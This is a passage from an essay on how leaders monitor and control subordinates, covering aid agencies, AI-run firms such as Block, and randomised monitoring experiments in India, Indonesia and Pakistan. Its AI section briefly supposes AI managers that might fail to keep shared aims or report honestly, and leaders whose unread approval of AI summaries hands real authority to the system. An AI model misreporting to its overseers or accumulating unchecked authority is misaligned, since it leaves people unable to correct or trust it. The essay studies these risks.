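He measured unpredictability with an index of state fragility and scored each agency's autonomy from 0 to 1. Agencies may mean different things by a good rating, so he compared each agency's projects only with its other projects. Every agency did worse in more fragile states. For the agency with the least autonomy, the model predicts ratings more than half a point lower on a six-point scale in a country about as fragile as Nigeria than in one about as stable as Armenia. For the agency with the most autonomy, the predicted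 drop is about 0.06 points.

The difference is large, but the evidence has weaknesses. The sample is only nine agencies, and tightly controlled ones may differ from the others in ways unrelated to control. The ratings came largely from the agencies themselves, though Honig found the same pattern after allowing for whether project staff, an agency's evaluation unit or outside evaluators had done the rating. He also found no sign that freer agencies were choosing easier countries. The autonomy score is more of a concern because he built it from surveys about matters such as whether an agency used the recipient government's accounting and purchasing systems, which bears only indirectly on how much freedom its field staff had. A small survey of aid experts produced similar scores, with a correlation of 0.73.

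His case studies describe the control more directly. In the mid-2000s, USAID and the UK's Department for International Development (DFID) both tried to improve how South African municipalities managed their money and services. DFID scored 0.80 for autonomy and USAID 0.36. USAID began by sending trainers to hold sessions on set topics and counting attendees, or "bums on seats", as one participant put it. The counts were accurate, but people who worked on the project told Honig that the training achieved little. DFID placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set many of their own goals. The advisers were often, though not always, able to change how the municipality worked.

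South Africa was fairly predictable, so unpredictability cannot be the main reason USAID's targets failed there. A better explanation is the nature of the task, since attendance at a course is a poor measure of whether a town can now manage its debts. IGC's *Choices, choices*, a review of Honig's book on the same research, lists this as a separate condition, so field judgement is useful either when the environment is unpredictable or when even the best available number is only loosely connected to the goal.

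### What the view predicts, and what would count against it

On this view, the benefits minister should check closely whether payments go out on time and whether staff are stealing, because everyone knows in advance what a failure looks like. But she should expect checks and targets to do harm when caseworkers have to judge whether a depressed claimant can work. Field experiments on closer monitoring can test this. Legislators often want numbers for both kinds of work. Honig notes in a policy brief for the Scholars Strategy Network that a US law has required federal agencies since 1993 to assess their performance in "quantifiable, and measurable form".

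Managers do not consistently follow the view's advice either. Van Triest and Williams (2024), in *Following the chain of command?*, surveyed 215 heads of units in professional services firms. The managers gave staff more freedom when the staff had specialised knowledge, as Aghion and Tirole would expect. But they gave less freedom when the work was harder to monitor, although this view often recommends relying on judgement in such cases. The survey cannot show whether the managers or the view is right, because it recorded how much managers said they delegated and did not test whether the work improved. Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and the researchers found many of them through their own contacts.

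Critics can also object that the view can explain almost any mixed result after the fact. If a target improves a school, the view's defenders can say that the target covered something countable, such as attendance, and if it makes the school worse, they can say that teaching needs judgement. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula allows similar explanations. For example, if a bonus improves both halves of a job, defenders can say that work on each half helped with the other. When targets failed in South Africa even though the setting was predictable, defenders could attribute the failure to the looseness of the numbers.

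In the 1980s, General Electric's head office gave its mature businesses little attention and ran them through budgets and bonuses, but involved itself closely in aerospace and medical equipment, where performance was harder to measure. Aghion and Tirole count this in their favour, because good measures allow a leader to step back. But if head office had left the high-technology businesses alone, a supporter of the view could also have claimed support from that, by saying that it was wisely leaving hard-to-measure work to the experts.

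Researchers can avoid this by classifying the work before they know how monitoring turned out, but they have seldom done so. *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy* notes that scholars often rely on Wilson's four types, although nobody had systematically measured the two dimensions behind them at any level of government. Honig did better by using an existing index of fragility, so he could have found that tightly controlled agencies coped just as well in fragile states.

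In a stricter test, independent judges would rate how well a manager can observe the work and its results in a range of the benefits agency's tasks. The agency would then introduce targets in randomly chosen offices, and experts would re-decide a sample of cases to measure quality. It would be strong evidence against the view if targets improved quality as much in tasks rated hard to observe as in the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation would fail if bonuses for speed repeatedly did not reduce accuracy in jobs where the judges had said beforehand that speed and accuracy compete for the same hours. Aghion and Tirole's would fail if officials prepared their proposals just as carefully after their superiors began to overrule them more often.

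## The view that AI will let leaders see everything

The earlier views all assume that a leader can look at only a tiny part of the work below. An AI system could read all 5 million claims that the benefits minister's caseworkers decide in a year. At 20p a claim, this would cost £1 million, or about a third of 1% of the caseworkers' wage bill if they earn £30,000 each. Some people in the technology industry conclude that leaders will soon be able to see everything and will need few or no middle managers.

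### A chief executive in every post

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagined a future company whose workers and managers are all AI systems that can do almost anything a person can.

Patel's example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, learns about the work of 200,000 employees from filtered reports, dashboards and meetings. Google could run as many copies of an AI version of Pichai as its chips allowed, and replace its 30,000 middle managers with them. The copies would review every change to the company's code, answer every customer and handle every negotiation. A central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would learn from everything the copies saw.

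Patel expects this to remove both main causes of control loss. Employees' goals would no longer differ from the company's, because the employees would all be versions of one mind. They would also hardly ever misunderstand each other, because they could exchange the numerical representations inside their models instead of putting their thoughts into words. In Williamson's formula, α would be close to 1 at every link, so a leader would lose almost no control by adding levels. Patel therefore expects such firms to grow much larger than today's, though he thinks they would still need profits and losses to judge whether their plans were any good.

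He was only 25% sure that firms would work roughly like this, and he conceded in a footnote that one problem would get worse. The AI running the company would know everything, while the shareholders would still know "roughly nothing". The benefits minister would be in the shareholders' position. An AI chief executive might oversee every claim in her agency very well, but the minister would have delegated the whole agency to a single agent that knew more than all her present officials together.

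Copies of one system may also make the same mistakes, so their errors would not cancel out the way honest human managers' errors can. A firm whose copies all erred in the same direction would eventually lose money, but the benefits agency would get no such warning because claimants can't take their claims to a competitor. Patel's argument also depends on the copies keeping the same aims and reporting honestly to each other. Researchers can test both assumptions in experiments with AI managers and monitors.

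### A company built on its own records

*From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay by Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha, proposes something a company could try now. Dorsey co-founded Twitter and runs Block, which makes the Square payment terminals and Cash App. Botha is a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. They published the essay on 31 March 2026, according to *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026).

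Dorsey and Botha start from the claim that hierarchy exists to route information. A Roman legion of about 5,000 men needed officers at every level, they write, because one person can manage only three to eight others. Large organisations have since faced the choice Simon described between narrow spans and few levels. Companies such as Zappos and Valve tried to do without conventional managers, but Dorsey and Botha think such experiments fail in large companies because nothing other than hierarchy has carried information well enough.

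Dorsey and Botha believe AI can now do this. Block's staff work mostly from home, so their decisions, plans, code and problems leave a written record. An AI system could read those records and keep an up-to-date picture of what people are building, what is holding them up and where the company's resources are going. They call this picture a "world model". Employees could consult it instead of waiting for a manager to pass information along.

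A second model would describe Block's customers from their transactions. If it showed that a restaurant was about to run short of cash before a quiet season, the system could put together a short-term loan and offer it before the owner looked for one, without a product manager having planned the offer. When the system could not put together what a customer needed, Block would learn from the failure what to build next.

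Block would then need only three roles:

- Individual contributors build and run the products and systems, and use the world model to make decisions about their own part.
- Directly responsible individuals take charge of a problem that crosses teams. One might spend 90 days on why a certain kind of merchant is leaving, with authority to draw on other teams.
- Player-coaches replace managers. They write code or design products themselves and help colleagues improve.

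Patel wants every decision to follow from one vision, while Dorsey and Botha want the people closest to customers to make more decisions themselves, because those people will know as much about the company as its leaders do.

### Results at Block so far

In February 2026, before the essay appeared, Dorsey announced in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* that he was cutting the company "from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000". He wrote that a much smaller team could do more and better work with the AI tools Block was building. He also wanted the remaining staff to build a model that would "fully orchestrate the company's operations".

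Block has done well since, but it was already doing well. Its year-on-year growth in gross profit rose from 9% in the first quarter of 2025 to 24% in the fourth. In the first two quarters of 2026 growth was 27% and 25%, according to Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The German investor report *Block Quartalszahlen* (2026) gives a figure of 22% for the third quarter. It also reports that Block's preferred measure of operating profit rose by 92% that quarter, while operating profit under standard accounting rules rose by 5%. Either increase could reflect the money saved by dismissing 4,000 people, whether or not software does their work well.

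The projected rise in Block's gross profit per employee also needs careful interpretation. Fortune (2026) reported that it would double to about $2 million in 2026 if the company met its targets. With 40% fewer employees, it would reach about $1.7 million even if gross profit stayed at the previous year's level.

Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) reported that each engineer was putting over 2.5 times as many code changes into use in mid-April as in January. If Block had cut engineers in the same proportion as other staff, the total number of changes would have risen by about half. The rate of incidents after a code change was over 70% lower than a year earlier, so it is unlikely that Block was just releasing more careless work. However, the company's figures imply that the rate had already roughly halved by the end of 2025, before it cut staff. A tool called Builderbot was making 15% of the changes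 almost by itself, with people making only the final decision to release them. But Key4biz's *Jack Dorsey* cites a Guardian report in which current and former employees estimated that about 95% of AI-written code still needed human intervention.

*Block lays off nearly half its staff because of AI* (Maruf, 2026) reports that in February Dorsey preferred one large cut to cutting "gradually over months or years". He warned that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. In November, however, Block told more employees, including some in customer and risk operations, that it was eliminating their jobs. Citing Business Insider, Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* says that the internal message mentioned better tools for routine tasks but not AI. Block has not disclosed how many jobs it cut.

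About nine months after the February cut, Dorsey defended his plan in an interview with Harvard Business Review. According to Xataka's *Jack Dorsey acaba de explicar por qué despidió a 4.000 personas*, he hopes to leave only two or three levels between himself and any employee. With 6,000 staff, two levels would require spans of about 18, and three would require about 9. The benefits agency would also have three levels with spans of ten and no AI, so this aim is more modest than the essay's. Dorsey also said that a person must still check whether what the company builds fits its values and strategy.

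Block may simply have employed too many people. It had 13,000 staff in late 2023, and Baller Alert quotes Dorsey admitting at about that time that the company had grown far faster than its business. Amrita Ahuja, the finance chief, told Fortune that the February cut was not about "bloat". Dorsey and Botha also have money at stake. Botha sits on Block's board, and Block now sells its internal AI tools to other companies as Builderlab, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元* (2026).

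Profits and code counts don't measure whether Dorsey, or anyone else at Block, knows more about the work than before. To find out, someone could ask staff and leaders what was delaying a sample of projects, and check whether their answers match more closely with the world model than without it.

### What the records leave out

An AI system that reads every record has only what people wrote down to work from. It would have found no repair instructions in the French tobacco factories, and the admission lists of the veterans' hospitals would have misled it as easily as they would a human reader. Applicants who found the New York welfare office shut may have left no record.

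People also know things that they can't put into words. A Chinese technologist who had once accepted Dorsey's approach writes in *AI提效思考* (2026), an essay on the business site Huxiu, that he found AI could complete a task and still miss what people wanted, because they couldn't describe it beforehand. He now proposes that people lead this kind of work and give AI the parts with clear boundaries. Similarly, an experienced caseworker may sense that a claimant is frightened of the partner sitting beside her, but be unable to explain how they can tell.

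Staff may also write differently once they know leaders are reading, just as Gouldner's gypsum workers stopped smoking when the inspector came. If the minister's AI searched messages for signs of a growing backlog, a regional manager could discuss the backlog by telephone instead. Staff would have good reason to stop writing frank notes to each other, which would be among the most useful things for the minister to read.

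Dorsey and Botha's partial answer is that people lie in surveys but their payments are facts. An AI can also compare records that different people made for different purposes. If a caseworker writes that she called a claimant three times and the telephone system logged no calls, the minister can learn of the discrepancy without visiting the office. AI agents may leave fuller records than people do. Block's Buzz, a workplace program released in July 2026, logs each agent's every action under that agent's own identity, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026).

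These answers work best for events that a computer records automatically. Payment records can prove that the agency stopped a claimant's money, but not that it was right to do so. Block has to interpret its data too, because a lender with a complete record of past payments must still guess who will repay the next loan. CNA's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026) reports that Block's losses on loans and other money owed to it rose by 65.6% in the third quarter, while its consumer lending grew by 40%. Block may have accepted higher losses in return for higher income, and Ahuja described repayments on its short-term loans as strong.

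### What managers do besides passing on information

Dorsey says in Sequoia's interview *Jack Dorsey* that hierarchy is "all about information flow". The history in the essay he wrote with Botha fits this poorly. A centurion had ten squads under him and a legion had ten cohorts, both more than the supposed limit of eight. Dorsey and Botha also write that Roman commanders held authority, and that Prussia created staff officers to supply talents its generals lacked. Those officers contributed judgement as well as information.

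Before the Challenger launch, a world model that read every engineering report and message might well have told senior NASA officials about the O-rings and the engineers' objections. But the managers at Marshall had heard those objections and disagreed. Even with the model, someone would still have had to judge the risk, and the engineers would still have needed a way to make their objections affect the decision.

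Dorsey and Botha accept part of this. In his August letter to shareholders, Dorsey wrote that judgement and trust would become scarce as AI made software plentiful. He and Botha leave ethical decisions, new situations and the most dangerous choices to people. These exceptions could cover a lot of work. A caseworker deciding whether a man with severe depression can hold down a job faces an ethical question, often an unfamiliar one, and a mistake could be disastrous for the man.

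The three roles also leave disputes unsettled. Suppose two directly responsible individuals want the same five engineers for the same 90 days. The world model can show both of them what the engineers are doing now, but someone has to decide whose problem matters more. If such disputes are frequent, Block may need middle managers again, even if it gives them a different title.

Knowing more does not give anyone the right to decide, either. In the *Bourgass* case, a perfect record of the prisoner's behaviour would have helped an official outside the prison decide on his segregation, but it would not have given the prison officers the right to make that decision.

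Giving leaders better information can even weaken their staff's initiative, as it does in Aghion and Tirole's model. Dorsey and Botha want staff to act without waiting for instructions, while a system shows both staff and leaders what everyone is doing. Staff will act without waiting only if they believe that leaders who see and dislike a decision will usually let it stand.

### A summary is still a report passed upward

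Suppose the minister's AI reads all 5 million claims and flags 1% as possibly wrong. Reviewing those 50,000 files at five minutes each would take her about 4,170 hours, more than twice her working year. She will ask for a summary and depend on it much as she used to depend on her officials' reports.

Someone has to tell the system what to include. If the minister asks only for what has changed since last week, the summary will leave out problems the agency has long accepted, as NASA's flight reviews did. If the system learns to recognise mistakes by studying decisions that officials have corrected, it may miss the mistakes they always make. Ahuja expects AI agents to appear on companies' organisation charts. She says in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) that the agents will need context and an understanding of their goals. People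 will therefore still have to pass orders down, and they can still word them badly.

Summaries are still useful. Patel suggests in another footnote that even AI systems might do better if they had to compress what they tell each other, because compression turns a lot of information into insight. He adds that leaders already have to force people to keep things simple.

Another big advantage of an AI summary over a report that has passed through three managers is that the minister can still consult the original files. She can ask which claims a figure is based on and check some of them against it, but this helps only if she does it. If she approves every summary unread, she keeps formal authority, but real authority passes to the system and to whoever decides what it reports.

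### What earlier technology did to authority

Computers made information easier to get long before AI could read files, and economists have measured who gained authority as a result. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2014) starts from a theory in which employees solve the problems they can and pass harder ones up. In this theory, a caseworker who can look up the law quickly will settle more claims herself, but if she can easily ask head office, she has less reason to learn the answer and head office will settle more of them.

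They tested the theory on manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe. Plant managers had more freedom to decide in firms with enterprise resource planning software, which brings together information such as orders, stock and costs. Production workers had more freedom in firms with computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both groups had less freedom in firms with internal data networks, which make communication easier.

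Firms that trust their plant managers might be more willing to buy planning software, so Bloom and colleagues used differences that firms did not choose, such as their distance from where the software originated and the cost of telecommunications in their country. The results became stronger when they did this.

AI can have both effects. It can explain an unusual rule to a caseworker, or send an unusual claim to head office with a full summary. Dorsey and Botha are betting on the first use, and Patel's firm pursues the second as fully as it can. If the benefits minister gave the system only to head office, decisions would probably move up to people who have never met the claimant. If she gave it to the caseworkers, they would probably settle more of the difficult claims themselves, and the minister might hear about fewer of them.

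## Whether closer monitoring improves the work

Even if the benefits minister could see more of what her caseworkers do, their work might not improve. They might check claims more carefully, or they might spend their time on paperwork that makes them look careful. Studies of monitoring in several governments seem at first to conflict.

### Nigeria and Ghana

Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, surveyed management in 63 organisations in the Nigerian civil service and used independent engineers' assessments of how complete 4,700 of their public projects were. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that made more use of incentives and monitoring completed less. Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2018), in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, found the same pattern in Ghana, using progress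 reports on 3,600 projects.

Monitoring could plausibly do this kind of harm. In Ghana, the negative association was linked partly to officials handling several tasks, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would suggest, and partly to officials' motivation and the effort they put into influencing their superiors. It also depended on how clear a project's targets were.

But neither study can prove that monitoring caused the poor results, because leaders may monitor an organisation more closely when it is already failing. Suppose that, without monitoring, one benefits office would decide 60% of its claims on time and another would decide 30%. The minister monitors only the worse office, which improves to 40%. Her monitoring has helped, but the monitored office is still 20 percentage points behind the other.

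Other differences between organisations could distort the comparison in the same way. A capable director may both trust her staff and finish her projects, and an organisation with difficult projects may need more supervision. The large number of projects in the Nigerian study doesn't solve this problem, because management differs mainly between organisations and the study in effect compares 63 organisations. Both studies also combine incentives with monitoring, so they cannot show whether a badly designed bonus or an inspection caused the harm.

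Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which officials to monitor. With enough officials, the two groups should be alike on average in everything except the monitoring.

### Telangana's telephone calls

In May 2018 the Indian state of Telangana began paying farmers about $55 an acre so they could buy seed and fertiliser before the monsoon. The scheme covered 5.7 million farmers. The state didn't have their bank details, so 498 local agricultural officers had to hand out cheques at village meetings. An average sub-district had about 10,000 farmers. Anyone who missed the meeting had to go to a government office and get approval from two officials.

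In *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery using Phone-Based Monitoring*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2020) chose 122 of these officers at random. The state's agriculture commissioner told them by video that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers to ask whether and when they had received a cheque, and whether anyone had demanded a bribe. The officers and their supervisors would then receive reports on each officer's performance. The state did not tell the other 376 officers about the calls.

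The researchers measured the outcome from bank records of cashed cheques, which covered all the farmers, including those without telephones. Where officers did not expect calls, 83% of farmers eventually got their money. The share was 1.3 percentage points higher where officers expected calls, so 7.8% fewer farmers went unpaid. The share paid before the monsoon also rose, by 2.4 points from 69%.

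These improvements were small but cheap. The calls cost about $36,000 and got roughly $1 million more to farmers, so each extra dollar delivered cost 3.6 cents. The quarter of farmers with the least land gained most, as the calls raised the share of them who cashed a cheque by 2.2 percentage points. The officers did not favour farmers with telephones, and they did no worse at testing soil, another of their jobs.

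The reports reached supervisors in July, when officers had already handed out about 95% of the cheques they ever would. Nobody could have used the reports to correct the work, so the improvement must have come from officers who expected their superiors to find out how they had done. The officers had no promised reward or stated punishment. They also could not know which farmers the centre would call, so they could not serve only those farmers well. Unpredictable checks work the same way in Calvo and Wellisz's model.

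Muralidharan and colleagues think the effect might have been larger if more officers had believed the calls were being made. Only 28% of the monitored officers they later surveyed were sure the scheme had started in their area. But the experiment covered a single round of payments, and officers might take less notice of the calls in later rounds if they found that nobody acted on the reports.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

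Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested a more intensive check in 608 villages on the island of Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using a government grant of around $8,800. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of being audited. In randomly chosen areas, officials told villages before construction began that government auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

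To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug ten small holes in each road and calculated how much material it contained. They also surveyed local prices and asked workers about their wages, then compared the road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand blows away even when nobody steals, so Olken built four short test roads to measure the normal loss.

In villages that faced only the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages expecting an audit. If audits had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and in one analysis the difference is less than five points. The evidence is stronger when Olken adds culverts, walls and other small works to the roads, which gives a difference of about nine points.

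The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits. Villages already audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the threat of an audit, as in Telangana. An audit cost $335 and reduced theft by an estimated $468 per village.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was missing. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt, and could not prove that anyone had stolen. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine.

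The benefits minister could expect something similar if she told caseworkers that auditors would examine every file. The caseworkers might divert fewer payments, but they would also learn what the auditors looked at.

### Nurses in Rajasthan

Audits in Indonesia had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending in those villages fell to about 6%. Village heads rarely faced prosecution, but voters who had heard the auditors' findings could vote them out. In an experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan, by contrast, the people who received the monitoring results were reluctant to act on them.

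Government health centres in Udaipur district were closed 56% of the time in 2002–03, mostly because the nurse had not come to work. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster worked with the district administration and a charity, Seva Mandir, to try to reduce these absences (*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, 2008). The charity installed tamper-resistant machines that stamped the date and time, and nurses at randomly chosen centres had to stamp a register three times on each monitored day. A nurse who missed more than half of her monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence. After a second such month, the government would suspend her.

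The researchers checked attendance with unannounced visits. At centres with one nurse, the charity monitored attendance on Mondays. Between May and October 2006, visitors found the monitored nurses at work on 59% of Monday visits, compared with 30% at the other centres. The exact size of this early gain is uncertain because visits to the other centres began only in September. From November to the following June, the figure was 43% in both groups. By July 2007, monitored nurses were less likely than unmonitored ones to be at work on a Monday.

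The official records showed more "exempt days", on which nurses were supposedly doing surveys or immunisation work elsewhere, but no rise in unexcused absence. The health officials above them had to approve these days and could have checked them, but refused to share their own lists with the researchers. Nurses also reported more faults with the machines, and some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp the register until the charity's staff met her at the centre to replace the machine, so she could avoid monitoring by staying away.

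Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to conflicting pressures on the health officials, who could hardly refuse a scheme that came from the head of the district but also had to deal with the angry nurses. Exemptions let the officials keep the scheme in force on paper while making it harmless, which is a clear case of decoupling. Since everyone had followed the rules, the head of the district had no grounds for disciplining anyone.

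In another Indian trial, a state government devised a system that recorded health workers' thumbprints at the start and end of each day. *Deal with the Devil* (2014), a presentation on monitoring in health centres, says that monitoring and incentives can improve health, but that other forms of corruption increase. It calls implementing such a scheme "problematic" even when the government had the idea. Local health officers expected doctors to be present only half the time and ignored attendance when they ranked their staff.

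The nurses' attendance was also a poor measure of what the district wanted, because they did not treat more patients even in the months when more of them came to work. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people may have given up on public clinics, needed longer to notice the change, or not wanted the care that the nurses offered. The minister could have the same problem if she made caseworkers spend more hours at their desks but claimants waited as long as before.

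### Who does the checking

Monitors have interests of their own. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an honest auditor risked losing customers. Some audits cost less than taking the measurements would have.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for a random half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. There was a 20% chance that an independent agency would repeat an auditor's measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

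Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to file such a reading. This held even in comparisons of reports by the same auditors, some of whom worked under both systems at once, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Pollution then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mainly at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Because all the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show whether random assignment, the repeat checks or the pay mattered most.

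Olken also tested whether the people who use a road can monitor its construction. In some of the Indonesian villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The invitations reduced the theft of wages, probably because workers came to defend their own pay, but not the theft of materials, which hurt everyone a little and gave nobody a strong reason to complain.

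His team also gave out anonymous comment forms in some villages. The forms reduced missing spending when schoolchildren took them home, but not when neighbourhood heads distributed them. The heads seem to have chosen people who were likely to approve of the project, since the forms they handed out came back with better marks. If the minister let regional managers choose which claimants to survey, she might hear mostly from satisfied ones.

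Official checks ("police patrols") may discourage citizens from making their own ("fire alarms"). In *Monitoring Corruption* (2020), Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalysed Olken's experiment and found that involving villagers considerably reduced missing spending where no audit was due, but that the effect disappeared where one was. People may see less point in complaining once they know that an inspector is coming.

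But leaders who wait for complaints may hear very little. India's subsidised food programme serves hundreds of millions of people, and by one estimate almost a third of the food never reached them. Yet Muralidharan and colleagues note that officials registered only 8,292 complaints about the programme between 2012 and 2016. The Telangana call centre avoided this problem by phoning farmers itself.

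### Where inspectors look

The same regulator in Gujarat also inspected factories itself. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate for some factories and assigned the extra inspections at random. Those factories complied with the rules only slightly more than before.

The regulator's inspectors had been choosing their targets carefully. Half of all factories received less than one visit a year, while those that inspectors expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. Random visits found fewer of the worst offenders. The researchers used the experiment to estimate a model of the regulator's choices. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model, since the experiment did not compare equal numbers of the two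 kinds of visit.

Random checks helped in Telangana, where any cheque an officer handed out could lead to a call. In Gujarat, a few factories caused much of the harm and the regulator could partly identify them in advance, so a random visit would often go to a factory with little to correct. But the regulator often guessed wrong, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better information would reduce pollution further.

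The minister could use both methods, sending experienced auditors to the offices that worried her most and checking a smaller random sample of files from every office. The random sample would show whether she was worrying about the right offices.

### Buying printer paper in Punjab

The best evidence that less control can improve government work comes from Punjab, a Pakistani province of 110 million people. Each government office has an officer who buys its supplies and must send the paperwork to the Accountant General's office, a federal agency, before paying a seller. The agency's staff can demand more documents and delay the payment. Sellers who expect to wait for their money may charge more. More officers said that incomplete paperwork would seriously damage their careers than said the same of overpaying.

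Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, randomly divided about 600 of these officers into four groups. The first group received more authority. They could spend a cash balance of about $1,000 without prior approval, and for other purchases they had a complete list of the documents that the monitors could lawfully demand. The second group could earn bonuses of half a month's to two months' salary for getting good value. The third received both the authority and the bonuses, and the fourth received neither.

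The researchers compared more than 21,000 purchases of 25 simple goods, such as printing paper and cleaning products, recording each item's features in detail. Officers with more authority paid about 9% less, without buying inferior goods or different quantities. Bonuses alone lowered prices by about 3%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The researchers estimate that the extra authority saved enough money to run five schools.

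The effect depended on how quickly monitors approved purchases. Offices lose any money they have not spent by the end of the financial year, so a monitor who holds up purchases until the last month has great power over them. Giving officers more authority made no difference where monitors approved less than about 22% of purchases in that month, but it cut prices by up to 20% where monitors were slowest. Bonuses worked better where monitors were prompt, lowering prices there by about 6%. This evidence is weaker than the overall result, because Bandiera and colleagues chose this comparison only after the experiment had begun.

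They explain the pattern with a model in which officers and monitors are each either good or bad. A bad one may be corrupt or just slow. To illustrate it, they chose these prices for the same item:

| | No monitor | Good monitor | Bad monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Bad officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

A good monitor restrains a bad officer, but a bad monitor makes everyone pay more. If *q* is the share of officers who are bad and *m* the share of monitors who are bad, removing the monitors changes the average price by

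10*q*(1 − *m*) − 35(1 − *q*)*m* − 15*qm*

If half the officers and half the monitors are bad, removing the monitors lowers the average price from 121.5 to 111.5. With half the officers still bad, monitors lower the average price only if fewer than one in six monitors is bad. This threshold depends on the invented prices, but in general, adding a level of supervision helps only if the supervisors are sufficiently better than the people they supervise.

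Auditors could still examine the officers' purchases after the end of the year. Officers in all four groups also had to enter their purchases in a new online system, and the research team visited offices at random to check the entries. So the experiment shows that officers can do better without a monitor who must approve each payment, but not how they would behave if nobody ever checked their purchases.

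The timing of a check matters. A monitor who must approve purchases beforehand can block good ones as well as bad ones, and can demand payment for approving them. An auditor who checks afterwards cannot hold up the work, but may find a mistake too late to undo it. The benefits minister might let caseworkers approve small emergency payments and check a sample afterwards, but require a second opinion before anyone stops a disabled person's income.

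### Why countable work is not enough

The trials only partly support the view, associated with Wilson and with Holmstrom and Milgrom, that leaders can control work whose results they can measure. Cashed cheques and the materials in a road are measurable, and monitoring improved both. But the price of printer paper is just as easy to measure, and the officers in Punjab did better with less control. Their monitors had mainly been checking documents, while the government wanted low prices. Attendance is also easy to measure, but monitoring nurses' attendance failed once their superiors stopped enforcing it.

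A leader therefore has to measure something close to what she wants, and someone has to be willing to act on the measurement. Telangana is a partial exception to the second requirement, because officers improved before anyone could act. They may have expected someone to act, and one round of payments was too short for them to learn otherwise. The Rajasthan scheme would also have looked like a success if the researchers had stopped after six months.

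These comparisons are less reliable than the trials themselves. Telangana and Punjab differed in their officials, their tasks, their monitors' interests and the timing of the checks, and no trial varied all of these separately. The experiments also dealt with payments, materials, attendance, pollution and prices. They did not test whether closer monitoring improves the decisions for which the view predicts the most harm, those that need judgement, such as whether someone with depression can hold down a job.

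### Five things a week

In February 2025, US federal employees received an email telling them to report five things they had accomplished in the past week. Elon Musk, then an adviser to President Trump, had started the practice through his Department of Government Efficiency. Employees who didn't answer risked losing their jobs, as Blackburn reports in *Trump administration rolls back Elon Musk's email*.

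Many agencies stopped enforcing the demand within months. NOTUS describes "months of backsliding" before the formal withdrawal, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, made in August, according to Reuters' *Trump administration formally axes Elon Musk's 'five things' email* (2025). It is unclear what leaders did with the answers. CBS News' *Trump administration officially ends "5 things" emails for federal employees* quotes OPM's director, Scott Kupor, as saying the office would no longer manage the process or use it internally. He explained that managers were responsible for knowing what their teams were doing and had "many other existing tools" for finding out.

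The emails may have made some people work harder, since Telangana's officers improved before anyone read a report about them. But those officers expected the call centre to ask farmers, who knew whether they had been paid, while federal employees described their own work and chose what to mention. A distant reader could not easily tell from five accomplishments whether an employee had had a good week, and the lists would leave out mistakes.

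If the benefits minister asked her 10,000 caseworkers for the same weekly email, reading each one for 30 seconds would take her 83 hours a week. If each email took ten minutes to write, the agency would lose about 1,670 hours of work a week. In that time, its staff could hold about 12,500 four-minute conversations with claimants, even if they spent half of it on unanswered calls.

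## Whether bad news reaches the top

A leader is unlikely to learn what has gone wrong from weekly emails like the ones Musk demanded. The benefits minister might learn of wrongly refused claims from her agency's figures, from claimants who complain, or from a caseworker who speaks up about colleagues. The people who would have to pass such news along often have reasons to soften it or keep it to themselves.

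### Ambulances that arrived just in time

In 2001 the British government began rating hospital trusts in England from zero to three stars each year, and it soon did the same for ambulance services. The ratings depended mainly on a few targets, many of them for waiting times, and the chief executive of a trust with no stars risked losing their job. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described this regime as "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

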